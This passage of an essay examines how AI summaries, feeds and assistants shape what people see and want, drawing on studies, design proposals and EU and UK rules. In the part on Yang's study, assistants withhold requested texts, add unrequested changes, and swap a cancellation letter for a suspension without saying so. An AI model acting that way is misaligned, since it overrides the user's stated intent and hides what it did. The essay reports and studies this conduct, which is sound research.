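An AI assistant with memory can create a similar loop through summaries. Suppose the shopper once asked for a quiet, light vacuum cleaner. When they later want a kettle, the assistant may emphasise noise and weight when it summarises reviews. The shopper asks a follow-up question about noise because the summary mentions it, and the assistant stores that too. After ten purchases, its notes would describe someone who cares about noise and weight, even if the shopper would have paid more for a kettle with spare parts.

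The shopper could correct this with one sentence, which is easier than retraining a feed by clicking. But the correction works only if the assistant follows it over its earlier impression of the user. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies cases in which the assistant doesn't. Six language models each had long conversations with a simulated executive about an employee he had removed. At the end, the executive asked for an email or announcement that went against the direction of the conversation.

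When five of the models received the same requests with no conversation history, they produced all 130 texts. After the conversations, those five produced only 153 of 225. Individual models ranged from 4 of 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all 45 for GPT-5.5. Across all six models, 36% of the texts they produced contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology.

Yang then tested how such behaviour affects people, using 360 participants and a scripted assistant. Participants imagined they had invested in a start-up, used the assistant to write a letter supporting it, and later asked for a letter cancelling the investment. For one group of 60, the assistant wrote the cancellation, and 53 people sent it. For another group of 60, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference, and 45 people sent it while seven sent a cancellation.

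After the faithful letter, 43% of participants said they now preferred to suspend the investment, compared with 70% after the substituted one. This looks like a change in what people were trying to do, but Yang asked them after they had acted, so some may have been justifying a letter they hadn't read carefully. Eleven of the 45 who sent the suspension letter still said they wanted to cancel.

The investment was imaginary. All the history came from a single session, so neither experiment tests memory that lasts for months. The scripted assistant also didn't learn anything from its users. The study adds to the loop a way for an outdated profile to affect what people do, even after they have said they want something else.

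### What would show that people had changed

To find out whether people themselves have changed, researchers would have to let them choose from a selection that the loop hasn't shaped. A narrower profile or viewing history isn't enough evidence, because either can result from what the software offered.

For the video app, this could mean showing everyone the same number of cooking, cycling and history videos before and after several months of use. Someone whose interests stayed the same would still divide their clicks 50%, 30% and 20%, while someone whose interests had moved might divide them 54%, 28% and 18%. The four-point difference in cooking would be hard to see in one person, but a study with about 400 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting it if the share of clicks on cooking varied between people with a standard deviation of 20 points.

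The study would also need a comparison group, since tastes change even without an adaptive feed. Researchers could randomly assign some people to a feed that adapts to their clicks and others to one that keeps its original mix. A third group could get feeds that had adapted to someone else's clicks. These would be just as narrow but wouldn't respond to the person watching, so researchers could test whether it matters that the system learns from the user's own choices.

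Researchers who follow up after people stop using the app should give them new accounts, so that old settings can't preserve the effect, as followed accounts apparently did on X. To test whether people's standards have changed as well as their tastes, researchers could ask them to rate a few excellent videos on topics the app had dropped. Someone who had merely stopped seeing history videos would still recognise a good one, but someone whose standards had narrowed might not.

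## When delegated filtering weakens independent agency and when it supports it

A filter that changes what people want may or may not harm them. A filter that spares people some reading can leave them freer to pursue their own aims. Much depends on whose priorities the filter follows, and on whether people could tell if it stopped following theirs.

### The case for filtering

In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up people's attention, so an abundance of information leaves them short of attention. He concluded that a new information system reduces the demands on their attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on. An assistant that reads 120 emails and shows someone 15 of them meets this condition, but one that writes a digest and leaves all 120 in the inbox doesn't, unless the person trusts the digest enough to skip the emails.

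People filtered information for others long before software did. Newspaper editors discard most of the day's reports, librarians buy a small share of the books published, and a financial adviser may mention three pension funds out of hundreds. Clients rarely feel less independent as a result, because they could not have compared hundreds of funds themselves.

Suppose Nadia gets 120 emails every working day and spends two hours reading them, a minute on each. If an assistant picks out 15 and she reads only those, she saves almost nine hours in a five-day week. If the assistant picks well, she can pursue more of her own aims than she could without it.

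Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a dilemma between losing agency and losing autonomy. Agency is the ability to act effectively on one's aims, and autonomy requires that the priorities behind those actions are one's own. People who face more choices than they can handle lose agency, while those who let software frame their choices risk losing autonomy, which he calls "autocomplete for life" in the extreme case. He thinks each loss tends to bring on the other, so refusing help isn't a safe option. For example, if Nadia sorts her mail by hand and misses a deadline in the 87th message, she hasn't become more independent.

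*Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) acknowledges that no one has enough time to control every part of their life. Its aim is for people to decide when and in what form they give up some autonomy. By that standard, Nadia can hand over her inbox and stay autonomous, as long as she decides what to hand over.

### Two accounts of autonomy

Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice someone's own. On one account, associated with Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, a choice is a person's own if they would endorse the desire behind it on reflection. Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who wants a drug and wishes he didn't. When he takes it, he acts on a desire that he rejects. Dworkin added a condition, procedural independence, which Subías-Beltrán and colleagues describe as concerning how people come to identify a desire as theirs. If someone endorses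 a desire only because another person deceived them, the endorsement doesn't count.

The other account focuses on how the influence works. In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined online manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Karen Yeung had raised a related worry about personalised nudges in 2017. A nudge changes what people do without removing any of their options, as when an employer enrols everyone in a pension plan and lets them opt out. Those employees all get the same form and can discuss it. Software can instead tailor a nudge to each person and keep updating it, so two colleagues may not know that it treats them differently.

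Here are three ways in which Nadia's assistant might order her mail:

| What the assistant does | Does she endorse the resulting choices? | Is the influence hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| It follows a rule she wrote, with family, work and bills first | Yes | No |
| It puts a charity's appeal just below family photos, because she gives more when she is in a good mood. She has long wanted to give more | Yes | Yes |
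| It puts shop offers first, under the label "You often open these". She keeps buying things and wishes she didn't | No | No |

The two accounts support the same judgment of the rule Nadia wrote, but different judgments of the charity appeal and the shop offers. A defender of the first account can say that the appeal helps her act on a wish she already had. A defender of the second will reply that the assistant used her mood without telling her, and could do the same for a cause she dislikes. The shop offers involve no secrecy, yet she is in much the same position as Frankfurt's addict. Each account identifies a problem that the other misses, so it seems sensible to ask both questions about any filter.

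Some evidence casts doubt on how strongly nudges work. Koralus notes that reliable framing effects are hard to find, that one famous effect shrinks as people gain trading experience, and that one reanalysis found no evidence for nudging after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. He is concerned about AI systems framing choices in nearly every part of life, because people learn a lot from one another's different attempts and would learn less if one system steered them all the same way.

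Sorting Nadia's email in order to influence her is different from leaving it in an order that nobody chose for that purpose. Defenders of nudging often reply that every choice has to be presented in some form, so somebody is always nudging. This is partly right about email, since even a newest-first list favours whoever wrote last. But Koralus points out that an arrangement doesn't need a designer, since many old cities got their layout without a planner. He accepts that some choices need defaults, because asking people to decide everything would exhaust their attention.

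### Judging a filter by what it withheld

Neither account covers a more ordinary kind of omission. Suppose the assistant moves the sailing club's newsletter to a folder because Nadia didn't open the last six. In the seventh, the club asks for crew for a trip she would have loved. Nobody exploited a weakness of hers, so this isn't manipulation as Susser and his co-authors define it. She also can't endorse or reject a desire to go on the trip, because she has never heard of it. At most, she can endorse the general rule of hiding newsletters she doesn't open.

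Subías-Beltrán and colleagues divide a decision into becoming well informed, forming a set of options and choosing among them. Nadia is completely free to choose among her options for that weekend, but the trip isn't one of them. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues warn that users may come to believe a system's output covers everything available.

She would find it hard to tell that this has happened. Say the assistant shows her 15 messages and 12 of them matter to her. If 13 of the day's 120 messages mattered, it missed one. If 30 mattered, it missed 18. Her screen looks the same in both cases, and she may reasonably conclude that the assistant is doing well.

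Nadia does find out about some omissions. The electricity company sends a reminder and her manager phones, but the sailing club finds someone else. She therefore learns mainly about messages whose senders have a reason to insist. If the assistant learns from her complaints, it will get better at spotting bills but not invitations. The employer who read only the top 20 applications had a similar problem with the people it rejected.

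A human secretary can make the same mistake, though he might mention in passing that the sailing club had written again. He would also know that Nadia used to sail, which the record of what she opens doesn't show. The assistant may have advantages of its own, such as keeping every hidden message in a searchable folder, but the folder helps only if she thinks to look there.

### Rational delegation and preference inversion

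After three years, Nadia might say that she would never go back to sorting her own mail. This could mean that the assistant serves her well, or that she has become dependent on it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, propose a way to tell these apart. In rational delegation, a person prefers AI help because the system has an advantage at the task, and either could still do the task alone or understands accurately what they have given up. Preference inversion requires three conditions to hold together:

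1. The person prefers to go on delegating.
2. They can no longer do the task unaided to the required standard.
3. They discount or deny the loss.

This is a theory, and Margondai and colleagues say that its central ideas still need testing. They cite evidence that skills fade, including an observational study in which doctors who had used AI routinely for several months found fewer precancerous growths when they performed colonoscopies without it. But they acknowledge that several of the studies they rely on are preprints or correlational. They also accept that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so the danger is greatest when there is no time to relearn, as for a pilot whose automatic systems have just failed.

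Margondai and colleagues predict that as people delegate more, their unaided performance will hold up for a while and then drop sharply once they pass some threshold. If skills simply decay with disuse, performance should fall gradually instead, and finding that pattern could prove the theory wrong. A test would have to follow individuals, because thresholds differ. If one person's performance drops sharply after six months, another's after a year and a third's after two, the group average will look like a gradual decline.

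The three conditions fit some tasks better than others. Without the assistant, Nadia can still open and read an email, but she lacks time. She may also lose the background knowledge that helps her judge a message, such as who is working on what. The third condition is hard to apply here, because she can't deny a loss she has never seen. And if she could sort her mail well but wrongly believed the assistant missed nothing, she would count as delegating rationally. With filters, this mistaken belief may be a more common problem than lost skill, and the theory doesn't cover it.

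Her preference may also have more to do with her circumstances than with her. If her colleagues use AI assistants to write more emails, an inbox she could once manage in an hour may become impossible to manage by hand. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues use the term "forced over-reliance" for cases where people have to rely too heavily on a system, for instance to avoid exclusion. They distinguish it from passive over-reliance, which comes from overconfidence in the system or from tiring of managing every detail.

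Losing a skill isn't always a loss of independence, either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. A sailor who prefers GPS, can't use the stars and doesn't mind the loss would meet all three conditions for preference inversion, but Sharma and colleagues would see no harm in it. Their approach seems more useful for filters than the preference inversion test. Whether Nadia still has her own idea of what makes a message important matters much more than whether she can still sort 120 emails quickly. If she came to consider important only what the assistant marks as important, her situation would resemble value capture.

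### Reliance in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues also looked for these problems in 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Claude models rated the conversations.

In their terms, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured potential, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. For value judgements, a mild case is a user who occasionally asks for Claude's opinion but keeps the final say, and a severe case is one who systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude. The approximate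 rates below come from Anthropic's own account of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind according to the paper, or about 9.5% according to Anthropic's account. The rate was under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rates are low partly because so many people use Claude to write code.

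The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it at once. The summary of this group includes phrases like "it wasn't me", which is close to how someone might describe an action that fails Frankfurt's test.

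Little of this looks like hidden influence. Users asked Claude what they should do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. Anthropic says people voluntarily gave up their judgement and Claude went along with it. This is a reason not to rely on the second account alone, since a person can openly ask for a decision, get one and later disown it.

Users' ratings were a poor warning sign. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. The approval rate fell below average where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, but stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users who have accepted a false belief have no reason to complain about it, as with Nadia and the invitation she never saw.

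Ratings also help to train assistants, so Sharma and colleagues checked whether this training could encourage disempowering answers. They tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such answers. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest didn't change the disempowering share much. This suggests that such training neither strongly encourages disempowering answers nor guards against them.

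In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, but vulnerable people may have started giving more feedback, or users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems.

### What chat logs can't show

The rates depend on how accurately a model can rate a conversation. In a check against human raters, over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Small errors also matter a lot for rare cases. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the reported rate. In a test, the first screening step dropped slightly over a tenth of the relevant conversations, an error that would lower the reported rates.

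A bigger limitation is that the researchers saw each conversation on its own. If someone sent a message Claude had written and regretted it a week later, the study would include the regret only if they told Claude about it in the same conversation. The study also had no comparison group. Some of these users might have sent an equally regrettable message on a friend's advice, or without any advice.

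The study found no signs of distorted value judgements in the December sample, but its method relied on users recognising the change and mentioning it. Someone whose standards had gradually shifted would probably consider the new ones their own, so we would expect few such signs whether or not the problem is common. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point, comparing such users to people who lose themselves in a relationship and notice only years later.

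Chat logs are also a better record of advice than of filtering. They contain what people asked and what the assistant answered, but not the questions people never thought to ask because a filter had removed the information that would have prompted them.

### What workers report about their own thinking

With surveys, researchers can at least ask people about what happens outside the chat window. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI in office work and similar jobs, and who described 936 examples of using it. According to PPC Land, workers who had more confidence in the AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported putting in more.

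The survey recorded workers' impressions of their own effort, and less effort isn't always worse thinking. Someone who trusts a calculator is right not to check its multiplication. Whether the workers were right to relax depends on how reliable the AI was for each task, which the survey can't establish. The news coverage still made the results sound like a loss of ability. Fortune (2025) linked leaning too much on such tools to "weaker critical thinking" and suggested that AI might leave employees stagnant.

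The direction of causation is also uncertain. Trust in the AI may lead people to think less, but an easy task could also produce high confidence and little effort. People may also be poor judges of their own thinking, especially if they have stopped doing some of it. The experiment in which people who had used AI later solved fewer reading problems when working alone is better evidence about skill, because it measured performance.

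Lee and colleagues also found that the kind of thinking changed. Workers described checking information, fitting the AI's output into their own work and overseeing the task. An editor does much the same with a reporter's draft, and it takes good judgement. But a worker could become very good at checking whether a summary's claims are true while rarely asking what it omitted.

### Which tasks people want to hand over

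People want to delegate some tasks more than others. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person judged nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), the average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), about 1.95 for both work and physical health, and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51).

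Communication, which included drafting messages and summarising conversations, also had the largest share of people who wanted the AI to do everything, at 25%. Nadia's wish to hand over her mail would therefore not be unusual. Across all tasks, 15% of answers were for complete automation and 16% were for no automation.

People who trusted the AI more wanted to delegate more of the task to it, about half a point more for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less. Privacy concerns made no detectable difference once the other factors were accounted for.

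Respondents who had already used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of it, by about 0.16 points. They may have learned that AI works well for the task, which would be rational delegation, or they may have grown dependent on it. People who like delegating may also have tried AI sooner. Respondents answered the survey only once, so it can't distinguish these explanations, and it didn't test whether they could still do the tasks alone.

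Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", where the AI does much of the work and a person keeps some involvement, oversight or the final say. One participant wanted the AI to find an appointment time but ask before confirming it. Participants asked for help or collaboration in 66% of written responses and asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48%, with some asking for both. They explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision in only 9%. Others may have taken their control for granted, but there is stronger evidence that people want to collaborate with the AI than that they want to supervise it.

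The tasks were hypothetical. All the participants had used AI before, more than half used language models at least daily, and 62% had a positive attitude towards AI. Their answers show what people familiar with AI think they would delegate, which may differ from what they do when busy. For example, people may say they would approve each message before an assistant sends it, but doing so takes some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

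### People with no expert to ask

In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" only for cases where someone adopts an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Asking an AI for information doesn't count by itself. They say there isn't yet enough evidence to tell how common delegation in this sense is, because most studies measure willingness or self-reported use.

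Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry that delegating to an AI may be worse than delegating to a doctor or lawyer. A professional's client can ask for reasons, argue and complain to a regulator, whereas an AI may give a single answer with no one accountable for it. They also give the strongest reply, which is that many people have no professional to consult. AI advice can give these people access to expertise, improve poor decisions and bring up alternatives they would never have considered. The two offer no data on how often AI advice helps in this way, and they stress that whether delegating to an AI is worse depends on what each person would otherwise have done.

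An AI's filtering can narrow or widen a person's options, depending on what other help they have. If a landlord refuses to return a deposit, a tenant who can afford a lawyer may lose something by asking an AI instead, such as a warning about a deadline they hadn't thought to ask about. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might otherwise have given up, so even an answer that lists three of their five legal options gives them more choices than they had before.

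The people with the most to gain from an assistant may also find it hardest to notice its mistakes. Sharma and colleagues estimate that in the Claude conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance or dependency, about a quarter of users had no working support from other people, and most of the rest had support with gaps. A well-informed friend might tell a tenant about the two missing options. A tenant with nobody else to ask probably won't hear about them, but without the assistant would miss the other three as well.

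## Designs and rules that keep other information within reach

An assistant that gives a tenant three of five legal options could also mention that there are two more. There are many proposals for keeping such information within reach, but few have been tested well. Some recent rules affect what search engines and feeds must show, though they mostly protect publishers and companies rather than readers.

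The simplest remedy is to remove the summary. An opinion piece in CounterPunch advises readers to hide AI overviews in their browser settings or switch to a browser that allows this. When Agarwal and Sen's extension hid the overviews, people opened more outside pages and were about as satisfied, but they missed any useful information in the overviews.

### Summaries that state what they left out

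A summary could end by naming the subjects it doesn't cover. Below the five sentences about the vacuum cleaner, the shopper might read, "Reviewers also mentioned delivery (9), spare parts (6) and the colour (4)." The shopper would have to open the reviews to learn what was wrong with the spare parts, but would now have a reason to.

A language model keeps no record of what it omits, so the software would need an extra step to identify omissions. It could list every point in the reviews, count how many people made each one, and check which are missing from the summary. This is manageable for forty reviews. For an AI answer, the software could list omissions only from the documents it had retrieved.

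The note also leaves things out. If it names every missing subject that at least a tenth of reviewers raised, it will include the spare parts but omit a lone report that the motor caught fire. A general warning that the summary may be incomplete avoids this problem, but it would probably do as little as an AI label because it gives the shopper nothing specific to look for.

The evidence for such notes is indirect. Conlon found that even redundant information draws attention to an attribute, so just seeing the words "spare parts" may make a shopper think about repairs. But a long list of omissions could distract the shopper from more important points.

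### Several summaries from different standpoints

A shop could show all three one-sentence summaries of the Samsung tablet review. This would reduce the effect of any one summary's selection or wording and make it obvious that a summary depends on its purpose.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a summary of benefits and a summary of harms moved attitudes by about the same amount in opposite directions. Showing both might therefore leave the average reader with about the same attitude as the search results alone would. But no participant saw both, and whichever summary came first might have more influence.

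The main drawback of showing several summaries is the time they take to read. At 240 words a minute, one 100-word summary takes 25 seconds and three take 75. Washington Post readers spent only 14 extra seconds per search when they got an AI answer, so many people would probably read the first summary and skip the others.

Someone also has to choose which standpoints the summaries take. Presenting a case for and a case against may suit a debate about taxes, but doing so for raw milk could make weak evidence look as good as strong evidence. Summaries for different kinds of buyer avoid this problem, but they help a person who keeps appliances for twenty years only if the designer thought of such people. If one model writes all the summaries, they may also share its faults, such as a tendency to drop qualifiers.

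### A small share of unfiltered items

A feed or an email assistant could reserve some slots for items picked at random from those it would otherwise hide. If someone reads 200 items a week and 5% of them are picked this way, they see 10 such items a week, or about 520 a year.

Suppose 2% of the hidden items are of a kind that the person would value but the filter ignores. The table shows the person's chance of seeing at least one of them.

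| Share of outside items | Outside items per week | Chance of a valued one in a week | Chance in 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 4% | 41% |
| 5% | 10 | 18% | 93% |
| 15% | 30 | 45% | Over 99% |

A 5% share would therefore be quite good at revealing that the filter is missing a whole category, but it would rarely surface a particular item. If the filter would hide 2,000 items in a week but shows 10 of them at random, each has a 0.5% chance of being shown, so Nadia would almost certainly still miss her sailing trip.

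Random items also help the software estimate a person's interests. The video app could use clicks on randomly chosen videos, because its earlier choices don't affect which of those videos appear.

In the closest test, Stray and colleagues used a news ranker that added posts from credible sources. It reduced polarisation slightly, but people reported worse experiences, even though the posts were selected to suit their interests. Random posts would probably annoy people more, since 98% of them in this example would be of no value to the reader. Reading ten random posts a week, at a minute each, would take ten minutes.

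Platforms would still need to filter spam and fraud out of these items. They would also have to decide where to draw the items from. A random post from accounts a person already follows may be too familiar to broaden what they see, while one from the whole platform may be in a language they can't read.

### Ranking criteria that people can read and edit

A platform could also show people how it ranks items and let them change the criteria. In the example with five posts, a user could then choose weights that put the hospital article first.

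The weights explain only part of a ranking. People who read them in Twitter's published code still couldn't tell why the software predicted they would reply to a particular post.

Changing a setting helps only if the software acts on it. Yang found that assistants sometimes followed the direction of an earlier conversation instead of the person's latest request. So a user who asks for more about health and less about crime should be able to compare the feed before and after the change.

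Many people may never change the settings. X users could already choose a chronological feed in 2023, yet about three quarters of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using the algorithmic one. Some of them presumably preferred it, so low use of a setting doesn't prove that it has failed.

People also can't add criteria they haven't thought of. The water company could edit its screening criteria every week and still never add the ability to calm an angry caller. Editing would work better if the company also reviewed a random sample of rejected applications, which could reveal what the criteria miss.

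### Forming a view before seeing the machine's

An assistant could ask people what they think before it shows them an answer, so that they have a record of their own standards to compare with it. A shopper might type "quiet, light and lasts ten years", then notice that the summary doesn't mention how long the machine lasts. This wouldn't help someone who had never thought about durability.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested prompts of this kind with 199 people making nutrition decisions with an AI's help. In one version, people decided first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Overall, these versions made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than versions that only explained the AI's reasoning. But people gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced this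 overreliance the most, so a company that competes on user satisfaction may not want to adopt them. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. The experiment is several years old, and it tested wrong suggestions rather than incomplete summaries.

Koralus proposes going further, with AI agents that ask questions in the manner of a Socratic dialogue, so that people examine their own judgements instead of accepting the way the software frames a choice. His discussion of pension plans illustrates a drawback. An employer can enrol everyone by default, enrol nobody by default, or require employees to choose before they continue. Requiring a choice removes the default, but it takes up employees' attention, and the order of the options may still influence them. If Nadia's assistant asked her about each of 120 emails, she might save no time, so such questions make more sense for a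 few important decisions.

### Richer descriptions of what people value

Even a well-designed filter needs some description of what its user wants. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual descriptions leave out too much. A preference ordering records that someone chose A over B but not why, so it can't distinguish a considered choice from an impulse or an addiction. Plain text, such as an instruction to support the user's wellbeing, leaves the model to work out what counts as a value and how to apply it.

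One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which would separate lasting values from passing wants and record how values support one another. For example, a shopper's current profile might contain only "prefers quiet, light appliances". A thicker profile might add that the shopper hates waste and so wants appliances to last. An assistant could then infer that the shopper would want a kettle with spare parts available, even if the shopper had never mentioned spare parts.

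This remedy addresses goals and standards more directly than the others. Edelman and colleagues want such a model to distinguish changes in values that people make for reasons they would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. A system that could do this might avoid both changing what Bob wants and locking him into his original preferences.

Edelman and colleagues point out that attempts to correct preferences for bias or addiction rely on outside judgements about what is good for people. Their own approach also needs such judgements, because somebody has to decide that compulsive scrolling doesn't count as friendship. They reply that a model can limit what counts as a value without favouring particular values, much as a grammar limits how sentences are formed without determining what people say. People who disagree about what counts as an addiction may doubt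 that the limit is so easy to set.

A detailed profile could also become fixed. It will still leave things out, and Ammann's argument about explicit criteria applies to long lists as well as short ones. People would need to revise the profile often and trust a company with intimate information about why they want what they want. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

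A better profile also wouldn't help much if the company had no reason to use it. In their example, a person wants meaningful connection, which the recommender measures as engagement, the company as daily active users and the market as quarterly revenue. They therefore want to change institutions as well as the software.

### Ranking and manipulation in EU law

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must say which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let people switch between them easily from the part of the site where the ranked items appear.

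Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

These articles make it easier to learn about a ranking or opt out of a personalised one, but they don't require a wider range of information. A feed without profiling could rank posts by overall popularity and give everyone the same narrow selection. Platforms don't have to make such a feed the default, and switching to it may not undo earlier effects, since people on X kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to. It is also unclear how far the two articles cover the text of an AI answer, as opposed to a list of items.

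The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these do all of the following:

- materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made
- cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to

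The ban has applied since February 2025.

The ban probably doesn't cover ordinary framing. A summary that emphasises a quiet motor may change which vacuum cleaner someone buys, but emphasis alone is hardly a purposefully deceptive technique, and a disappointing purchase is unlikely to count as significant harm. The Act's recitals also state that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if an investment assistant deliberately hid the risk of losing one's savings. The ban would be hard to apply to small shifts in what millions of people consider important, because such shifts need not lead to any particular decision or serious harm.

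### The UK's requirements for Google search

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has used its powers over companies with entrenched market power to regulate Google's search results and AI answers. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), dated 3 June, lets publishers withhold even a single page of their material from Google's AI features and bars Google from penalising them in ordinary search results for doing so. "Publisher" here means anyone who makes content available on the web.

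Google must also take reasonable steps to attribute material clearly and accurately in AI answers and give people a clear way to reach it. It must consider source diversity alongside design aesthetics and the user's experience, so the rule sets no minimum for how varied the sources must be. Google objected that an early draft could force it to display dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA then removed a reference to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer, partly because such sources are hard to identify.

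The CMA also dropped a plan for Google to disclose measurements of how factual its AI answers are. It accepted that publishing these for Google alone could put the company at a disadvantage. Google must still explain what it does to ensure and measure factuality.

Clear links help people who want to check an answer, but Google users rarely click them. The right to withhold material could make AI answers narrower if many good publishers use it. In the long run, it could also make answers broader by helping those publishers negotiate payment and stay in business. According to the CMA, Google has nine months to make all the changes, which gives it until early March 2027, so it is too soon to measure the results.

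The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which followed on 17 June, requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including inside AI answers. For example, it can't favour a website because the owner buys advertising. Google must also give 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers can act on, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. It doesn't have to disclose everyday improvements or anything that would help people manipulate the results.

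These rules address unfair treatment of websites, which is a different problem from a narrow selection of results. Google (2026) responded to the proposals that it already designs its ranking to show the most relevant, highest-quality results. A search engine could fairly apply one standard of relevance to every page and still rank the only page about spare parts thirty-first.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute wanted the requirements to go further. In *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026), the institute argued that the package, then still a proposal, would fail because it didn't address the causes of Google's market power.

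Another proposal would give people more choice over which service filters what they see. In September 2026, the CMA proposed that Google show Android and Chrome users a choice of search services when they first use the product, and prompt them to choose a default once a year. The list could include AI assistants. The consultation has closed, and the CMA expects to decide by the end of the year (*Google's general search services*, 2026). More choice would broaden what people see only if the services leave out different things.

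### The Munich ruling and summaries that are true but selective

In January 2026, a Google search for a German publisher's name and the word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with the claim that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The overview had linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

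The publisher and a related company complained to Google and then went to court. On 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court granted most of the injunction they wanted (LG München I, 2026). The court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each violation. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

German courts had limited search engines' liability because the engines mainly help users find other people's pages. The Munich judges held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement because it has its own wording and structure and, in this case, included claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google therefore couldn't rely on the Digital Services Act's protection for companies that merely host what others write.

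Google argued that people could check the links. The judges replied that being able to disprove a statement through further research doesn't normally remove liability for it. They compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, and added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

The ruling is interim. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google as saying the decision is not yet final, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that the company will appeal.

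Even if the ruling stands, it won't help the vacuum cleaner shopper. As LG München I explains, people and companies must generally tolerate true factual statements about themselves, even damaging ones. A claim "between the lines" is unlawful only if it is a factual claim that readers are compelled to infer. The shopper may conclude from the summary that nobody complained about repairs, but five accurate sentences about noise, weight and dust don't compel that conclusion. The right to sue also belongs to whoever the statement is about. The manufacturer could sue over a false complaint, but it has no reason to object when a summary leaves out a true one.

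Liability might encourage such omissions. The Munich judges expected Google to show that damaging factual claims were true, and didn't accept anonymous customer reviews as sufficient evidence. A company that summarises reviews therefore takes a legal risk if it states that a manufacturer sells no spare parts, and avoids it by leaving the subject out. It might reduce the risk by writing that six reviewers complained about spare parts, but the court didn't rule on such wording.

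In EU consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading omissions, where a trader leaves out important information that buyers need to make an informed decision. This might apply to a shop whose summary hid a serious complaint about a product it was selling. The rule is harder to apply to a news digest, because the reader isn't buying anything and people disagree about what is important.
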